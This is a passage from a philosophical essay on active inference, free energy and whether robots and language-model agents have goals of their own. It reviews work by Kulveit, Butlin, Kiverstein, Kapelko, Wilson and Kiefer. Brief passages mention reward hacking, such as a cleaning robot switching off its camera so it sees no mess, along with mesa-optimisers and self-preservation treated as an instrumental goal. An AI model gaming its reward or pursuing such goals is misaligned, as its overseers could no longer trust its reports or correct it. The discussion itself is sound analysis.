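| Thermostat | Yes | No | No |
| Robot programmed with active inference | Yes | Yes | Not usually |
| Language-model agent | Probably | Only if developers add this | No |

The thermostat is the simplest case. We can write down a free energy that its behaviour reduces, but no part of it calculates that quantity. If the heater breaks and the room gets cold, the thermostat itself is not damaged.

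The robot does calculate free energy, but its programmers chose the model that defines it. If they give a preference of 0.99 to being at the bottom of a cliff, the robot will minimise expected free energy by driving over the edge. A second robot, with a preference of 0.99 for a full battery, will drive to its charger. Both robots do the same calculation equally well, but only the second survives. Even the second robot isn't precarious in the way a cell is, because it stays in one piece when its battery runs flat and works again once somebody charges it.

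A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and an agent built on one can also act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that operate web browsers and desktop environments, and that chain tools in workflows they plan and monitor. *The Shadow Self* (2026) explains that many agents also have a memory. *ComplexMCP* (2026) represents such an agent as a loop. The agent receives an observation, such as a user's request or a tool's output, and combines it with its internal state to select an action, which may affect the next observation.

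If text is the agent's only contact with the outside, the path-based version of a Markov blanket probably holds almost automatically. It is less clear whether the agent calculates free energy. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the training reduces the surprisal of the piece that came next. Variational free energy is useful when surprisal is too hard to calculate, but here the computer can calculate surprisal directly. When the agent is in use, it normally doesn't need to calculate either quantity.

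Developers can add the calculation, though. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) proposes a control layer that uses expected free energy to decide whether an agent should ask a question, call a tool or get on with the task. Suppose a user asks for changes to "the report", and eight files are equally likely to be the right one. A yes-or-no question that splits the files into two groups of four yields 0.69 nats of information, while asking about a single file yields only 0.38. If asking a question carries a penalty equivalent to 0.5 nats, the agent should ask the first question but not the second.

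Dutta and colleagues offer this as a design principle, without claiming that language models already work this way or that active inference differs in kind from reinforcement learning. An agent with this layer would calculate expected free energy, but its developers would still set its preferences and the penalty for asking a question. Nor would the agent need the calculation to persist, since the file that stores the model stays intact whether or not the agent edits the right report. A company might withdraw an agent that performed badly, but the agent would then be like the electricity control centre near Reading, which lasts because people want what it provides.

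### Language models as unusual active inference agents

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argued that language models already fitted active inference fairly well. They compared training to perception and treated a model's outputs as its active states. People publish those outputs or follow the advice in them, and some of the effects appear in the text developers use to train later models. So a model could, in principle, bring the world closer to its predictions.

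The main difference from an animal was that this loop hardly closed. Developers trained a new generation of a model only about once a year, and little of what the previous one had done fed back into training. Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways to tighten the loop: training new models on the published outputs of old ones, fine-tuning models on their conversations with users, and updating them continuously. They predicted that tighter loops would make models more self-aware and give them a drive to change the world to reduce prediction error. They compared the effect on self-awareness to a person watching dozens of security camera feeds who waves to find herself on the screens.

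Tools have since closed a different feedback loop, in which an agent changes a program, runs it and sees the result within the same task. In 2023 Kulveit and colleagues could point only to minimal versions of this, such as live web search. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) objects that language models never realise they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them, but this objection is weaker now that an error message from a tool can prompt them. The feedback from tools enters the text that the agent is currently working with and needn't change the underlying model, whereas Kulveit and colleagues mainly had in mind a loop from deployment back to training.

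A closed loop may not be enough to produce the drive they predicted, and *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) helps to explain why. It compares two ways of training a system. In supervised learning, the system receives an input, produces an output and is then given the correct output. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned to label photographs this way. The labels it produced did not affect which photograph came next, and even if they had, the training method would not have taken that effect into account.

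Learning to predict existing text seems similar. Suppose a model writes a sentence that thousands of people copy, which makes the next year's text easier to predict. Training on that text would reward the model for predicting the sentence but not for having written it. It is therefore unclear why reducing prediction error this way would teach a model to make the world more predictable, even if its outputs quickly returned as training data.

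Reinforcement learning does credit actions for their later effects. Suppose that opening a door earns nothing, but picking up the treasure behind it earns 10 points, and that the system discounts rewards by a tenth for each step of delay. Once it has learned that picking up the treasure earns 10 points, it raises its estimate for opening the door from 0 towards 0.9 × 10, or 9 points, and so comes to open doors because of what follows. Butlin argues that this kind of history gives a system goals, whereas AlexNet has only a function, as a heart does. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* adds that some systems that search ahead with a model of their environment can reasonably be said to act for reasons.

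Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, so agents built on these models are at least candidates for having goals on Butlin's account. Such an agent might well change the world to suit its goals, as Kulveit and colleagues expected. But those goals would come from the rewards rather than from a general drive to reduce prediction error.

### A source of values

Someone has to choose an artificial system's rewards, but this doesn't settle whether its goals are its own. Natural selection and our parents shaped much of what we want, and we still call our wants our own. Enactivists look instead at whether the system has anything at stake.

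In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese argue that artificial intelligence has yet to produce an agent that is the source of its own values, needs and goals. They think this also creates a practical difficulty, because anything an agent knows might be relevant to what it should do next, and it can't check everything. A hungry animal has less of a problem because food already matters to it. Most active inference models avoid the difficulty because their modellers list the available policies in advance. Dutta and colleagues' agent has to propose a small set of actions before it can score them, so it can't use the scores to choose which actions to propose.

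Building a machine with a metabolism is hard, so Kiverstein and colleagues look to habits as another source of values. A smoking habit, for instance, depends on processes in the smoker's brain, muscles and surroundings, and those processes depend in turn on regular smoking. If the smoker stops for long enough, the habit dies out, so it is precarious even though the body would be better off without it. A robot with a network of such habits could evaluate situations by whether they help keep the habits going. Kiverstein and colleagues suggest giving each process in the network its own Markov blanket, with the active states of one keeping the sensory states of another in their usual range. They leave the formal models to future research.

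A robot doesn't have values just because its habits support one another, just as the water cycle doesn't have purposes because its processes do. Kiverstein and colleagues also require adaptivity, so the robot would have to detect when its habits were at risk and act to protect them.

Kiverstein and colleagues' example of adaptivity is a simulated bacterium from Tschantz and colleagues. But the modellers built in its preference for positive gradients, and nothing happens to it if it never finds food, so the example doesn't show where a value could come from. Kiverstein and colleagues raise a similar objection themselves, that a model of autonomy may lack autonomy, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. Habits might give a physical robot values of its own, but this simulation is little evidence that they would.

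*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* denies that language models are genuine agents, because they don't sustain themselves and because people define what counts as success for them. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) set a lower threshold for agency. They require that an agent's history, abilities and surroundings always influence its actions and goals, and that its actions and goals influence those factors in turn. They thought that a language model with the right memory and tool modules could qualify. An agent that keeps notes on its failures and sets itself different targets the next day seems to come close to meeting this threshold.

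These accounts disagree partly because a goal can be an agent's own in two senses. The agent may have formed the goal itself, or it may stand to lose something if it fails. Language-model agents plausibly have goals of their own in the first sense, because they form many intermediate goals that nobody gave them, but it is much harder to see what they stand to lose.

### A proposed measure of agency

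Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, offers a formula for agency:

A = α·L_Curiosity + β·L_Empowerment + γ·L_Mesa

The Greek letters are weights. L_Curiosity measures how badly the system predicts what happens. L_Empowerment measures how much the system's actions can affect what it senses later, and is high when the system has many possible actions with distinct, reliable results. L_Mesa covers the goals of "mesa-optimisers", which emerge inside a trained system and may optimise for a different objective from the one used in training.

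On this account, an agent is a representation of accumulated experience that sustains itself by balancing curiosity and empowerment. To measure a system's agency, we would find a reward function that explains its behaviour, standardise it so that equivalent reward functions count as the same, and calculate its distance from the reward function of an ideal agent. A smaller distance means more agency. A program could score well without a body, but a thermostat presumably wouldn't, because it neither explores nor acts to increase its options.

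Kapelko hasn't tested the measure on any system. The evidence is a table that classifies six goals useful for many purposes, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, as forms of curiosity, empowerment or both. This is weak support because almost anything useful gives its owner more options.

The formula also has a sign problem. Kapelko says that agents minimise A and maximise empowerment, but if β is positive, minimising A would favour systems that can't affect anything. No term in the formula measures whether an agent sustains itself, although the definition requires it to. Kapelko concludes that agency is likely to emerge when developers train large models, but the argument relies mainly on how closely a large network could approximate the agency function, which doesn't show that training would produce such a network.

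Empowerment itself is easier to assess, because *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) calculates it for a simulated agent in a small maze. One arm of the maze contains cheese, the other gives a shock, and a cue reveals which is which. An agent that enters either arm must stay there.

| Situation | Options with distinguishable results | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first move | 2, because left and right look equally uncertain | 1 |
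| After seeing the cue | 3 | 1.58 |
| In either arm | 1 | 0 |

Wilson and colleagues, who include Friston, interpret these scores as intermediate, high and zero agency. But an agent that sees the cue and then gets the cheese it wants drops from the highest score to the lowest, although its preference for cheese hasn't changed. Empowerment therefore seems to measure how much control a situation allows, not whether the agent has a goal. Wilson and colleagues also point out that if we count only the actions the agent would choose, one that loves cheese always scores zero. The score also depends on how we describe the observations. In a standard version of the maze that records the agent's position separately, empowerment is at its maximum before the first move. Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs and preferences by hand and didn't apply the measure to language models.

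### Simulating and instantiating

Suppose a digital computer simulates the bead on a spring. If we run the simulation twice with the same starting number for its random-number generator, the bead follows exactly the same path both times. The computer's circuits treat a range of voltages as a 1, so the heat that jostles the electrons doesn't affect the simulated bead. A real bead, by contrast, wanders because its surroundings jostle it.

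In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) argues that a digital agent can formally minimise free energy while its physical dynamics have nothing to do with free energy. Kiefer compares it to a sign made of flaming letters, whose message doesn't depend on how the fire behaves. A living thing's physical fluctuations, by contrast, are part of how it forms beliefs and desires, so its information processing can't outlive its body. Kiefer holds that genuine motivation requires this strong form of "mortal computation". Hardware that represents probabilities with its own thermal noise might achieve it on a small scale, so the argument doesn't rule out artificial agents.

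According to Kiefer, the lack of genuine motivation explains why programs "hack" their rewards. For example, a cleaning robot might switch off its camera so that it no longer detects any mess. Kiefer accepts that drug addicts do something similar but thinks people can also change their motives in ways a program can't, because any change a program makes to its reward has to serve the reward it already has.

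This may identify a real difference in flexibility, but physical noise doesn't seem to make a goal one's own. The real bead is governed by its own fluctuations, but it wants nothing. Kiefer uses "life" and "agency" broadly enough to include a fire, so the condition can't explain what is special about wanting something in the ordinary sense. Replacing a robot's random-number generator with a source of thermal noise wouldn't obviously make its preferences any less the engineer's.

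Wiese and Friston (2021) use the free energy principle to draw a related distinction about consciousness. They allow that a system could carry out the computations associated with consciousness without being conscious. One thing it might lack is the right pattern of causes. In an animal, some internal states act directly on the states of its boundary. When a conventional computer simulates the animal, the simulated brain and skin are both sets of numbers in memory, and a separate processor has to fetch and update them, so the simulated boundary isn't a boundary in the machine. But a chip that didn't separate memory from processing might have these direct connections without being alive.

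Functionalists reply that the right organisation is enough, whatever the system is made of. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) distinguishes three relations that people tend to group together as "simulation".

| Relation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| External simulation | An observer interprets the machine's states as standing for those of something else |
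| Implementation | The machine's states change as the computation requires, for every relevant input |
| Intrinsic realisation | The states are also real distinctions in the machine's own workings, not groupings an observer chose |

Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness depends only on a system's intrinsic causal and computational organisation, then anything with the same organisation as a conscious system is also conscious, even if we call it a simulation. They don't claim that current digital systems qualify, but they ask anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious to say which relevant structure it lacks. Defenders of the argument about memory and processors name such a structure, but they still have to explain why it matters for consciousness.

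The functionalist reply is more persuasive about goals than about self-repair. Two programs playing chess inside a computer are really playing chess, whereas a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. Having a goal seems more like playing chess, because it depends on how a system's predictions and preferences control its actions. We can change a program's predictions and preferences as well as a mouse's, and an agent that books a flight has booked a real one. Self-repair is more like the rainstorm, because a program that simulates replacing a worn part leaves the computer it runs on just as worn.

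Functionalists can therefore accept that a program has goals and still deny that it has the kind of stake in them that a cell has. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes computational functionalism from an "organismic" kind, which holds that the important causal powers belong to the living organism but might be possible in another material. A robot that had to keep rebuilding its own decaying parts might have those powers, and its goals would then matter to its survival. We still wouldn't know whether it felt anything.
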